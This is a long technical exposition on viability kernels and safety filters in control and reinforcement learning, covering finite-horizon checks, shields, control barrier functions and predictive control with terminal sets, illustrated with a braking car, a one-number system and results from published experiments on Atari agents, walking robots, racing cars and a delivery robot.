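Bertsekas gave a counterexample with a single number as the state. A stripped-down version works as follows. The constraint set contains the numbers from −2 to 2 except for −1 and 1. At each step the controller chooses u between −2 and 2, which gives z = 2x + u, and the next state is

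z + 1 if z is zero or more, and z − 1 if z is negative.

The next state is therefore never strictly between −1 and 1. From x = 0 the controller can choose u = 0.001 and land on 1.001. From there the excess over 1 doubles at every step even under the strongest push back (u = −2), as in the one-number system, and the system passes 2 at step 11. A first move to 1.000001 postpones this to step 21. The controller can make the first excess as small as it likes but not zero, because the state 1 is outside the constraint set. After N rounds, the remaining states are

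K_N = { x : |x| < 1, or 1 < |x| ≤ 1 + 1/2^N }.

All the states strictly between −1 and 1 pass every finite check, but none of them is viable. Putting −1 and 1 back into the constraint set makes these states viable, because the controller can then move from any of them to exactly 1 and hold the system there with u = −2.

Bertsekas's own version has four extra states at −6, −5, 5 and 6. The viability kernel is {−6, 6}, while the states that pass every finite check also include −5, 5 and the whole interval between −1 and 1. From 5 or −5, one action passes checks of every length because it leads into that interval. At the next step, however, the right action depends on the horizon, so even a first move that works for every finite horizon can lead to certain failure. Restarting the calculation from the intersection removes the interval in one round and −5 and 5 in the next.

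These examples depend on infinitely fine choices, which no digital controller has. Bertsekas points out that when a computer solves the problem, the sets are finite, so the calculation stops. But a finite model of the platform would have some lowest speed above zero, and a robot moving at that speed could pass a very long check even though it must eventually fall.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The braking car violates one of them because its constraint set isn't closed. The set contains the states 1 m, 0.1 m and 0.01 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but not the state at the wall at 10 m/s, which is a crash. Longer checks still find the car's kernel, because any crash that braking can't prevent happens within the time the car would need to stop.

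### Random transitions

Wang and Zhang prove a version of the theorem for systems whose next state is partly random. Their Pre(K) is the set of states from which some action leads into K with probability 1. They require a closed constraint set, a compact set of actions, and transition probabilities that are *weakly continuous*, meaning roughly that a small change in the state or action only slightly shifts the distribution of next states. The proof again uses an action common to a nested family of compact sets. Under that action, the next state lies in each K_k with probability 1, so it also lies in their intersection with probability 1.

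Here the kernel is the set of states where the probability of ever violating a constraint has a greatest lower bound of zero over all policies. Without compactness, the recursion can reject states that belong in the kernel. Suppose that in some state the controller picks a positive whole number n once, violates a constraint with probability 1/n, and is otherwise safe forever. Larger numbers bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, so the state is viable under the definition. But the first round removes it, because no choice makes the risk exactly zero. Compactness and continuity prevent this by ensuring that some policy attains the lowest risk.

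Requiring probability 1 is strict. If the action "stay" in the four-state example led to B once in a million steps, round 4 would remove A as well, and the kernel would be empty.

### What a finite check can prove

Where the theorem holds, the calculation eventually rejects every unviable state. But unless the sets have stopped shrinking, it can't confirm that a remaining state is viable, because a state that has passed a thousand rounds may still be rejected in the next.

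*Optimal semicomputable approximations to reachable and invariant sets* (Collins, 2006) shows that this imbalance applies to any computer program that receives its information about the dynamics and the constraint set as a stream of better and better approximations. Such a program can converge to the kernel from outside, using the same shrinking sets, but in general it can't converge to it from inside.

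One of Collins's examples is the rule x(t+1) = 2x(t), with no choice of action and the constraint that x stays between 0 and 1. The states that survive N steps are those from 0 to 1/2^N, and the kernel is the single state 0. But if the true rule were 2x + 0.000001, the system would move from 0 to 0.000001, then to 0.000003 and 0.000007, and would eventually pass 1, so the kernel would be empty. However precise the program's information is at any moment, it can't rule out some error of this kind, so it can never confirm that 0 is viable.

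A program can confirm viability where there is some room for error. Collins proves that the best possible approximation from inside consists of sets that lie in the interior of the constraint set and meet one further condition. From every state in such a set, the controller can move the system into that same set's interior. In the one-number system with a = 2, the states from −0.99 to 0.99 form such a set, because the strongest push moves the system from 0.99 to 0.98. The same is true for any limit below 1. At exactly 1, the strongest push only holds the system where it is, and the slightest error in the model could make the state unviable. So a program could confirm all of that system's kernel except the two end points, whereas in Collins's example it could confirm nothing. Collins adds that exact algebraic methods may settle such cases when the rule is known exactly, but that the results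 may have no physical meaning.

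## How far ahead does a check need to look?

A search for a safe plan rejects every unviable state only if its horizon is at least as long as the longest delay before an unavoidable failure. That delay may be one step or hundreds, and in the one-number system it has no upper limit. In experiments with learning agents, a short look-ahead improved results greatly in some tasks, while a much longer one brought no improvement in others. A finite horizon is enough when there is a known way to stay safe after it ends from every state that passes the check.

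### Simulating a policy or searching for a plan

A check can look N steps ahead in two ways. A *policy simulation* runs the current policy forward for N steps and raises an alarm if the policy breaks a constraint. A *search* looks for any sequence of N actions that breaks no constraint, and raises an alarm only if it finds none. The states that pass a search form the N-step viable set, K_N.

A state that passes a policy simulation also passes a search of the same length, because the policy's actions are one safe sequence. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy can fail even from a viable state.

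Suppose a driver approaches the wall at a steady 30 m/s and intends to brake fully at 50 m. With brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s², it will hit the wall 2 s after the driver starts braking. The last point at which it can still stop is 90 m from the wall. If a check runs continuously during the approach, it first raises an alarm at these distances:

| Horizon | Policy simulation | Search |
|---|---|---|
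| 3 s | 80 m | 67.5 m |
| 6 s | 170 m | 90 m |

Both three-second checks warn too late. When the car is 100 m away, the three-second simulation ends with the car too close to stop in time, but it raises no alarm because the simulated car hasn't hit anything. The six-second simulation warns while the car still has 80 m to spare.

The six-second search raises its alarm as the car crosses the 90 m mark, an instant too late. A controller that relies on a search therefore has to check the state a proposed action would lead to before taking that action. It also has to be ready to carry out the plan the search finds. At 95 m the search passes the car because full braking would save it, whatever the driver intends.

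A search with too short a horizon can keep approving actions until no safe ones remain. A three-second search lets the driver coast until the car is 67.5 m from the wall. At that point it accepts only full braking, and a moment later it rejects full braking too.

### Experiments with a limited horizon

A *safety filter* checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a shield. A filter with a limited horizon only approximates this behaviour, because it can't recognise every action that makes failure unavoidable.

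In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues tested a filter that searches five steps ahead. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. They called a property "shallow" if, for every violation, the player could still have avoided it at some point in the previous 10 frames. In Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, but the player can prevent this by holding fire just before it happens. In Bowling, by contrast, a player who misses all the pins made the mistake hundreds of frames earlier, when throwing the ball.

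Without the filter, all seven trained agents violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties held for all of them. Each agent was tested from 30 slightly different starts. The filter uses the game emulator as its model. It simulates the agent's own policy first, and searches for an alternative only if that simulation reaches a violation. With the filter, agents trained by two algorithms, DQN and IQN, satisfied the shallow properties without further training.

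The filter did much less for the other properties. For 26 of the 43, every run of the DQN agent contained a violation with or without the filter, and for the IQN agent the number was 21. Giacobbe and colleagues blame the short horizon only for the missed throw in Bowling, which would take a look-ahead of hundreds of frames to prevent. They do not say how many of the other failures had the same cause.

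Later filters replaced the emulator with a learned model. He, León and Belardinelli (*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, 2021) trained neural networks to predict what would follow an action, and simulated the current policy in that model. Their filter looked two steps ahead in a grid world and six in a driving task where a car must stop near a cliff edge. In a grid world with a fixed layout, it reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode. In the driving task, when the controls had a 50% chance of sticking at each step, violations fell from 0.54 to 0.18. He et al. point out that an agent with a bounded filter can still reach an unsafe state if the delay between an action and its violation exceeds the horizon.

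*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) looked further ahead by simulating 15 steps in a learned model and extending the look-ahead to 30 with a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the penalty for future violations. A backup policy took over unless the filter classified at least 99% of 512 simulated futures as safe. In five Atari games, the filter reduced violations during training by 21% to 97%. These figures come from one training run per game. They don't show how much the longer horizon helped, because the five-step filter was too slow to use during training, so the two were never compared.

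*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) compares horizons directly. In a version of Pacman with moving ghosts, a filter that looked two steps ahead instead of one lowered a normalised count of violations from 0.82 to 0.65. A third step lowered it to 0.57. Meanwhile, evaluation time rose from 0.01 s to 0.66 s. A fourth step raised it to 27 s, and the paper gives no safety result for that horizon.

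A more recent experiment covers a much wider range. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps in five simulated tasks. Their filter normally permits an action only if some continuation keeps the estimated risk of a violation over the horizon at or below 5%. It learns the probabilities it needs as the agent explores. Two of the tasks gave very different results, averaged over 100 repetitions:

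| Horizon (steps) | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads task, the agent chooses one of two roads and then has to follow it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a filter horizon of 75 steps or less, the agent took the risky road and was unsafe exactly as often as an agent with no filter. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road. A 75-step horizon reaches the end of the risky road only when the agent is 25 steps past the junction and can't turn off.

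In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Every increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its rewards. Some of this caution comes not from better foresight but from the 5% rule, which allows less risk per step as the horizon grows. If the risk is the same at every step, the rule allows about 0.85% per step over 6 steps, but only about 0.026% per step over 200.

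The horizon hardly mattered in the other three tasks. In one, an aircraft has to avoid another plane and each episode ends after 20 steps, so looking beyond that point adds no information. The share of unsafe episodes in that task stayed between 8.2% and 8.3%.

Legged robots show a similar trade-off between foresight and caution. A slight scuff of the foot may not topple a robot at once but can put it in a state from which it can't recover. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a neural network on simulated runs of a four-legged robot to predict whether it would fail within a set number of control steps. Longer horizons were better at catching delayed failures, but they made the network harder to train and could make it too cautious in conditions that differed from its training. A fall many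 steps later is weak evidence that the present state is dangerous, since something in between may have caused it, so Ju and colleagues give less weight to training examples in which the failure comes later.

Some recent tools check safety over an unlimited number of steps. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that builds a model of a grid world and calculates, for every state and action, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching lava. An unlimited horizon is practical here because the grid has finitely many states.

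### When a finite horizon is enough

If the braking car never exceeds 30 m/s, a six-second search finds its viability kernel exactly, because no plan can delay an unavoidable crash beyond the v/b = 6 s it needs to stop from that speed.

At ten steps per second, this requires a horizon of 60 steps. The number depends on the highest speed and the weakest braking the check must allow for. A top speed of 60 m/s doubles it to 120 steps, and a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s² raises it from 60 to 75.

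**Tasks that end.** If every episode ends after 20 steps, as in the aircraft task, a 20-step check covers the whole episode. Giacobbe and colleagues also relied on episodes ending when they tested their agents without the filter. Once a game had started, the game and the agent were both deterministic, so the researchers could follow each run to the end and see whether it contained a violation. This works only if nothing after the end matters. For example, a check that stops when one aircraft has passed another won't detect whether the first has enough fuel left to land.

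**Systems with finitely many states.** Engineers who verify software and computer chips often use *bounded model checking*, which looks for an error in all runs of a system up to a chosen length. If it finds none, a longer run might still contain one. A *completeness threshold* is a length such that, if no run up to that length contains an error, no longer run does either.

Each state that the system can reach has a smallest number of steps needed to get there from the start. When the error is entering a bad state, the largest of these numbers is a completeness threshold, because any reachable bad state is within that many steps of the start.

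Bounded model checking looks for a run that fails, while a planner looks for one that stays safe. This makes bounded model checking suitable for a fixed policy in an environment that can behave in several ways. When a fixed policy runs in a deterministic system with n states, checking n steps is enough, because a run that stays safe that long has returned to an earlier state and will keep repeating the same safe states.

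These thresholds exist for every finite system, but they can be enormous. A 32-bit counter that rises by one at each step and causes an error at its maximum value takes about 4.3 billion steps to reach that error. An Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1024 different patterns, or about 10^308, which is too large to be useful as a horizon.

**Systems that settle down.** For a system with a fixed controller, control theorists call the set of starting states from which the system stays within its constraints forever the *maximal output admissible set*. In 1991, Gilbert and Tan gave conditions under which a check of finite length finds this set exactly, a property known as *finite determination*.

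In a small example, the state is two numbers, x and y. Each step turns the state by a quarter circle and shrinks it by 10%, so (x, y) becomes (−0.9y, 0.9x). The constraint is that x must stay between −1 and 1, while y can take any value. The state (0.5, 1.2) satisfies the constraint now but breaks it at the next step, when x becomes −1.08. From (0.5, 1.1), x next becomes −0.99, which is allowed.

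One step of look-ahead is enough for this system. After two steps the state is (−0.81x, −0.81y), so the new value of x is smaller in size than the original. After three steps it is smaller than after one, and so on, so if the constraint holds now and at the next step, it holds forever.

Gilbert and Tan's theorem applies to linear systems in which every deviation from rest dies away. The constraints must bound the measured quantities and leave some room around the resting state, and it must be possible to work out the whole state from those measurements over time. Any state that meets the constraints for the first few steps then lies in a bounded region. From there the system settles towards rest, so after some fixed number of steps it can no longer reach the constraint's edge. This can take longer when deviations die away slowly.

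The footstep is a natural unit of look-ahead for a walking robot. In *Controllability and viability* (2013), Zaytsev and Ruina studied a simple walker with a point mass on two massless legs. They calculated the states from which it can take n steps without falling, and the states from which it can reach a target walking speed within n steps. As n grows, the first region shrinks and the second grows. In this model, the two regions approach the same set, so a walker that can avoid falling forever can also reach the target speed.

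Two steps were enough to reach the target from most of that set, and from all of it when Zaytsev and Ruina set a minimum duration for each step to reflect how fast a real leg can swing. A later paper, *Two steps is enough* (Zaytsev, Hasaneini and Ruina, 2015), reports the same result for most starting and target speeds if the actuators are realistically strong. The result is for the model walker, though the researchers note that some experiments on human balance agree with it.

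Two steps should be least adequate for robots that swing their legs quickly. In the pendulum model, the N-step capture region reaches a fraction 1 − r^N of the distance it would reach with unlimited steps, where r is closer to 1 for a leg that swings faster. Two steps therefore reach 96% of that distance if r is 0.2, but only 36% if r is 0.8. *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) similarly found that two steps were generally enough, but that a robot with powerful actuators and a short maximum step length still benefited from more.

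Engineers have used such horizons on real robots. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes a two-legged robot whose planner tries to supply at least two and preferably three footsteps at a time, because later ones have much less effect on the present motion. Each footstep takes 2 s, so the plan covers 4 to 6 s.

A controller can hold some systems still in any state that breaks no constraint. The constraint set is then controlled invariant, so it equals the viability kernel and contains no unviable states. The controller therefore only has to check that its next action breaks no constraint.

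The grid world that He and colleagues used is such a system. The agent can stay on its square and the unsafe squares don't move, so a filter with a perfect model would need to look only one step ahead. The violations that remained with their two-step filter must therefore have had other causes, such as errors in the learned model.

Being able to stand still doesn't always keep an agent safe. In Pacman, a ghost can catch an agent that doesn't move. The robot with too little charge to reach its charger can stand still for 400 steps, but its battery runs out anyway. The braking car can always start to brake, but it may be too close to the wall to stop in time. An operator who can halt a software agent likewise needs to know whether the halted state is safe.

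### The condition these cases share

In each case, we can identify a set S of states from which a known policy keeps the system within its constraints forever. For the car, S contains the parked states. For a walker, it can contain the standing states, and in a finite system it can contain any state on a loop that avoids failure. If every state that passes an N-step search has a plan that ends in S, the search accepts only viable states, because the system can follow the plan for N steps and then switch to the known policy.

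Where nobody can prove this for all states, a check can test each state separately and accept it only if it finds a plan that ends in S. Every state it accepts is then viable, however short the horizon. But a short horizon makes the check reject some viable states. For example, a three-second search that requires the car to end up parked would reject every state at 30 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear road ahead, because the car takes six seconds to stop.

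A larger set S reduces this problem. If S contains every combination of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/(2b), the car only has to end the horizon in a state from which it could still stop, rather than stop within the horizon. Predictive control uses a *terminal set* in this way.

The set of states from which a walking robot can take two steps without falling may include some unviable states. If standing is safe, the set from which it can come to a standstill within two steps contains only viable states, but it may leave some out. The viability kernel lies between these two sets, so if they coincide, two steps are enough to find it exactly.

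*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses a known safe set to make safety independent of the horizon. The designer must already have a fallback controller and know the states from which that controller can keep the agent safe forever. The filter simulates the agent's policy for N steps. If a possible path leaves the known set, the filter plans a different route, and it never executes an action that could take the agent out of the set. The guarantee therefore holds for any N. A longer horizon only helps the agent find a better route, and it takes more computation.

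### Why the right horizon is hard to find

For a search that accepts any surviving plan, the required horizon is the longest time that any plan can delay failure from an unviable state. Calculating it directly requires knowing which states are unviable, which is the same as knowing the kernel. An upper bound is enough, but it has to come from a separate argument, such as one based on the car's stopping time. Without that argument, the longest delay seen in experiments is only a lower bound on the required horizon.

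Trying longer horizons until the results stop changing isn't reliable either. In the crossroads task, Brorholt and colleagues got the same reward and the same rate of unsafe episodes with horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps. At 100 steps the unsafe episodes disappeared, so a designer who had stopped at 75 would have wrongly concluded that the horizon made no difference.

The completeness thresholds of finite systems are often hard to calculate too, because finding the most remote state can take as much exploration as the check itself. A cruder bound is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. This is always long enough, since a shortest route never repeats a state, but it can be much longer than necessary. In a system of 1,000 states that all link directly to each other, any state can be reached in one step, but the longest run without repetition takes 999 steps.

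Searching many steps ahead can also take too much computation. An Atari agent has up to 18 actions at each step, so an exhaustive search covers about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. Filters usually need to check far fewer. Giacobbe and colleagues note that a safe sequence is easy to find from most states, and that the agent's own policy often provides one. The search takes the most computation when safe sequences are rare, which is also when the filter matters most.

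Policy simulation avoids this growth because it follows only the policy's choices, but small errors in the model accumulate over a long simulation. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the risk over n steps can be estimated to within a margin ε if the model's error at each step is at most ε/n. They define this error as the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. With their margin of 0.09, the error per step can be at most 0.003 for a 30-step look-ahead and 0.0003 for a 300-step look-ahead.

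## How can a test of the next step guarantee safety for all time?

A one-step test can guarantee safety for all time if it checks that the next state lies in a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. Every state in such a set has an action that keeps the system in the set, so a controller that passes the test now can also pass it at the next step, and at every step after that. The infinite horizon matters only when someone builds the set, and the running controller only has to check one step ahead.

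### The induction

Let S be a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set C, which means that every state in S has at least one action that keeps the next state in S. Suppose the system starts in S and the controller only takes such actions. By induction, the state is in S at every step, so the controller always has such an action available. Since S lies inside C, the system never breaks a constraint.

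The rule "never enter the failure set at the next step" doesn't guarantee safety for all time, because it keeps the next state in C rather than S, and C usually isn't controlled invariant.

The induction relies on a model that predicts the next state correctly. If there are disturbances, every next state they could produce has to lie in S. The induction also doesn't cover what happens between steps. Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, point out that a path can leave the constraint set after one step and return before the next, and they recommend checking the path between the two states as well. For example, a car at 30 m/s covers 3 m in a tenth of a second, so testing its position ten times a second could miss a collision with a thin barrier.

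### Correcting an unsafe action

In the one-number system with a = 2, the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose the state is 0.9 and a controller proposes not to push (u = 0). The next state would be 1.8, which is within the constraint |x| ≤ 10. From there, the strongest push toward zero would keep the state within the constraint for three more steps, at 2.6, 4.2 and 7.4, but the state would then reach 13.8 and violate it. A four-step search would therefore accept the proposal, while a one-step test against the kernel rejects it because 1.8 is greater than 1.

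An action passes the test if 1.8 + u lies between −1 and 1. The controller can't push harder than −1, so the permitted actions run from −1 to −0.8. The smallest correction to the proposal changes it to −0.8, which moves the system to exactly 1, where −1 is the only permitted action. The controller has more choice further inside the kernel. At 0.5 the permitted actions run from −1 to 0, and at 0 every action the controller can take is permitted.

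Viability theorists call this assignment of permitted actions to states the *regulation map*. Bouguerra and colleagues computed one in advance for a simulated robot and gave it to a simple controller that reacts only to the present state. They tested seven scenarios, some with moving obstacles, that combined limits on collisions, speed and visibility, and the robot never violated a constraint.

### A filter with a fallback policy

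A safety filter uses such a test to supervise a controller designed for another purpose, or even a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for motor racing that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible. The filter doesn't need information about how the driver or controller chooses actions, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, so it can also supervise a learned policy.

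A filter can work without an explicit description of S if the designer supplies a fallback policy and a small set of states where that policy is known to be safe forever. At each step the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. It simulates the fallback policy from that state.
3. If the simulation reaches the small set without breaking a constraint, the filter executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback policy's action for the present state.

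S is the set of states from which the fallback policy succeeds. An accepted proposal leads to a state in S, because the filter has simulated the fallback from that state and found that it succeeds. If the filter rejects a proposal, the system takes one step along a path on which the fallback succeeds, so it stays in S. The guarantee holds as long as the system starts in S.

For the braking car, the fallback can be full braking and the small set can be the parked states. Suppose the driver keeps a steady 30 m/s and the filter acts ten times a second. At 95 m from the wall, the filter lets the driver continue, because the car will be 92 m away at the next step and needs 90 m to stop. At 92 m, continuing would bring the car to 89 m, so the filter overrides the driver and brakes fully. The car stops 2 m from the wall.

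A filter that looked for the smallest correction would brake at only about 1.7 m/s² during that step. This would put the car on the edge of the kernel, and the filter would then have to brake fully until the car stopped at the wall. The fallback filter intervenes more abruptly, but it only has to run a simulation rather than search for an action.

The choice of fallback determines how early the filter intervenes. If the fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the car needs 180 m to stop from 30 m/s. The filter then overrides the driver about twice as far from the wall, even though the car's brakes are just as strong.

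### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes S with a formula. It assigns each state a number h(x), which is zero or positive in S and negative outside it. In the discrete-time definition given by *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), h is valid if every state in S has an available action with

h(next x) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x),

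where α is a fixed number greater than 0 and at most 1. If α = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in S. A smaller α also limits how fast the system can approach the edge, because h can lose at most a fraction α of its value in one step.

If every action satisfies the condition, h(x(t)) is at least (1 − α)^t·h(x(0)) after t steps. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) uses this bound to prove that a system that starts in S stays there, since the bound can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

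For the one-number system, h = 1 − |x| is valid for every α, because the action u = −x holds the state still and leaves h unchanged. At x = 0.9, h is 0.1. With α = 1, the permitted actions run from −1 to −0.8, as before. With α = 0.5, h must be at least 0.05 at the next step, so the range shrinks to −1 to −0.85. Actions between −0.85 and −0.8 would also keep the system in S, but the filter excludes them so that the state approaches the edge more gradually.

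For the braking car, the margin d − v²/(2b) is a valid barrier function, since full braking keeps it constant.

At run time, the filter searches the actions that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to the proposed action. This calculation is small because it involves only one step. Finding a valid h is harder. Massiani and colleagues say it is often as challenging as designing an optimal controller.

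Suppose someone chooses h = 2 − |x| for the one-number system, with α = 1. The filter is then meant to keep the state between −2 and 2, a much tighter range than the constraint |x| ≤ 10 allows. But once |x| exceeds 1.5, even the strongest push toward zero leaves the next state outside this range. From 1.6, for example, the lowest next state the controller can reach is 2.2. No action satisfies the condition there, so h isn't a valid barrier function.

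Failure becomes unavoidable before the filter runs out of acceptable actions. From 1.2, the strongest push leads to 1.4 and then to 1.8, and the filter accepts both moves. At 1.8, it rejects every available action. A smaller α can't prevent this, because it makes the condition stricter without adding any available actions.

Such an error can be hard to notice. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes a common design in which the filter may break the barrier condition at a penalty, so that it always returns an action. The guarantee applies only while the condition is met. With h = 2 − |x| and a heavy penalty, such a filter would keep pushing almost as hard as it could while the state moved further away.

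### Predictive control with a terminal set

*Model predictive control* plans a sequence of N actions, carries out the first, observes the new state and plans again. To rule out plans that end in an unviable state, the designer can again require every plan to end in a terminal set S, which must be controlled invariant and lie inside C.

If the controller finds such a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, and the proof constructs the next plan from the present one. Suppose the present plan consists of the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_(N−1) and passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_N, all in C, with x_N in S. The controller carries out a₀ and arrives at x₁. Because S is controlled invariant, some action b leads from x_N to another state in S. The sequence

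a₁, a₂, …, a_(N−1), b

is therefore a valid plan from x₁. It follows the rest of the old plan to x_N and then takes one more step within S. The controller doesn't have to use this plan and can choose a better one, but it will never be left without a plan.

Without a terminal set, this argument fails at the action b, because x_N may have no safe continuation. Suppose the one-number system starts at 0.9, with a controller that plans three steps and pushes as little as possible (it minimises the sum of the squared actions). If the plan only has to satisfy |x| ≤ 10, the controller doesn't push at all, since 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 are all permitted. Its first step takes the system to 1.8, outside the kernel. The controller can still find a three-step plan from there, and the first push of that plan, about −0.84, takes the system to 2.76. From 2.76, even three full pushes would end at about 15.1, so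 no three-step plan can stay within the limit. The system violates the limit three steps later, but only a different first action from 0.9 could have prevented this.

If the third state must also lie between −1 and 1, the plan from 0.9 begins with a full push to 0.8. By the proof above, the controller will have a plan at every later step.

The terminal set can be much smaller than the kernel. Suppose it contains only the state 0, where the controller can hold the system without pushing. Under the strongest push, the gap between a positive state and 1 doubles at every step. The system can therefore reach 0 within N steps if the gap is at least 1/2^N, which means that a plan exists from every state with |x| ≤ 1 − 1/2^N. The table compares this limit with the limit for a search that accepts any surviving plan:

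| Planned steps (N) | Largest x accepted, plan must end at 0 | Largest x accepted, no terminal set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.500 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 2.125 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 1.281 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.009 |

Both limits approach the kernel's limit of 1 as the horizon grows, the first from below and the second from above.

A *predictive safety filter* applies the same idea to actions proposed by another controller. It searches for a plan that ends in the terminal set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. Schoellig and colleagues note that this shifts work from the design stage to run time. The designer only needs a small terminal set, but the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step, whereas a barrier function requires more work at the design stage and less at run time.

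### The cost of a smaller set

Any controlled invariant set within the constraints gives the same guarantee, so a designer doesn't need to find the whole viability kernel. But a smaller set makes the filter reject harmless actions. If S is |x| ≤ 0.5 in the one-number system, the filter rejects u = 0 at x = 0.4 because the next state would be 0.8, although a filter that uses the kernel would accept it. The smaller set also gives no guarantee for a system that starts at x = 0.9, even though that state is viable.

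Not every subset of the kernel is controlled invariant. For example, suppose a designer requires the braking car to stay at least 50 m from the wall and go no faster than 20 m/s. All the permitted states are viable, since the car needs only 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. But a car that is 50 m away and moving at 20 m/s will be closer than 50 m at the next step whatever it does, so it must leave the set. A better way to add a margin is to treat the wall as 5 m closer. The resulting set, d ≥ 5 + v²/(2b), is controlled invariant because full braking keeps the car in it.

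A smaller set leaves room for error. If S is |x| ≤ 0.9 in the one-number system and an unexpected gust moves the state to 0.95, the state is outside S but still in the kernel, and a full push brings it back to 0.9.

A filter needs a rule for states outside S, because its usual test may have no solution there. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution, and that solution steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. No such rule can prevent failure once the system has left the kernel.

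If designers know how large the errors can be, they can allow for them when they compute the set. Suppose a disturbance can shift the state of the one-number system by up to 0.05 in either direction at each step. The largest set the controller can then guarantee to stay in is |x| ≤ 0.95. At x = 0.9, the controller must push with at least 0.9 instead of 0.8, so that even the worst disturbance leaves the state no higher than 0.95.

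### Racing cars

Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, used an approximate viability kernel to drive miniature cars around a track 37 cm wide. Their planner chains together three 0.16 s segments of constant velocity and picks the chain that gets furthest along the track. The original planner generated all possible chains and discarded those that left the track, but the chain that got furthest often ended where the car could no longer stay on the track. The new planner keeps only chains whose segments end in the kernel, which contained about 35% of the grid points on the track.

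They compared the planners in simulations of 200 s, or about 23 laps:

| | Without the kernel | With the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lap time | 8.77 s | 8.57 s |
| Time steps off the track (of 10,000) | 10 | 0 |
| Median planning time | 43.7 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Longest planning time | 334 ms | 8 ms |

The clearest gain is in planning time. The controller had to act every 20 ms, and the original planner was too slow for that. The new one was faster because it could drop a chain as soon as one segment ended outside the kernel, but the kernel had to be computed in advance, which took about five hours. The simulation is weaker evidence about safety, since even the original planner rarely left the track. With a finer grid, the new planner cut the lap time to 8.39 s but left the track in 3 time steps.

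These violations don't contradict the induction, because the planner used a simpler model of the car than the simulation did. The mismatch was larger with real cars. In a 200 s run, the car was too close to the edge of the track, or off it, at 42 time steps. When the car was in a state outside the kernel, the planner planned as if the car were in a neighbouring viable state. If there was none, the car made an emergency stop.

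Liniger and Lygeros also tested a smaller kernel that allows for the error introduced by the grid. It produced similar lap times on the empty track, with 1 violation in simulation and 46 with the real car. But with one arrangement of obstacles on the track, the smaller kernel became empty, partly because their model of the car couldn't stop. The planner with the ordinary kernel still found a way through.

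### A delivery robot

Derajić tested terminal sets on a delivery robot that drove at a constant speed towards a point behind unfamiliar obstacles. The robot replanned ten times a second. The first planner required only that each planned state be clear of obstacles. The second also limited how fast the distance to an obstacle could shrink, using the barrier condition with distance as h. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) had combined predictive control with barrier conditions in this way. The third planner required the plan to end in a terminal set that a neural network estimated from the robot's current view.

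Each planner attempted the same ten obstacle layouts with each horizon. The success rates were:

| Horizon | Distance only | Distance as a barrier | Learned terminal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 s | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 s | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 s | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The robot moved at 0.5 m/s and its tightest turn had a radius of 2 m. It travelled only 25 cm in half a second, so a planner that looked only half a second ahead would detect an obstacle too late to steer around it. Distance isn't a valid barrier function for this robot, because the robot can't stop and no action satisfies the condition when it is just in front of a wall. The planner that used distance as its barrier function therefore still needed a long horizon.

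With ten layouts, each success or failure changes a rate by 10 percentage points, so the differences at 3 s could easily be due to chance. The gap at the short horizons is much larger, and it also appeared in simulations with 100 runs per setting. In those simulations, the learned terminal set raised the success rate by up to 52 percentage points over the better of the other two planners. The extra computation was small. With the half-second horizon, planning on the robot took 4.9 ms on average, compared with 2.7 ms for the planner that used only distance.

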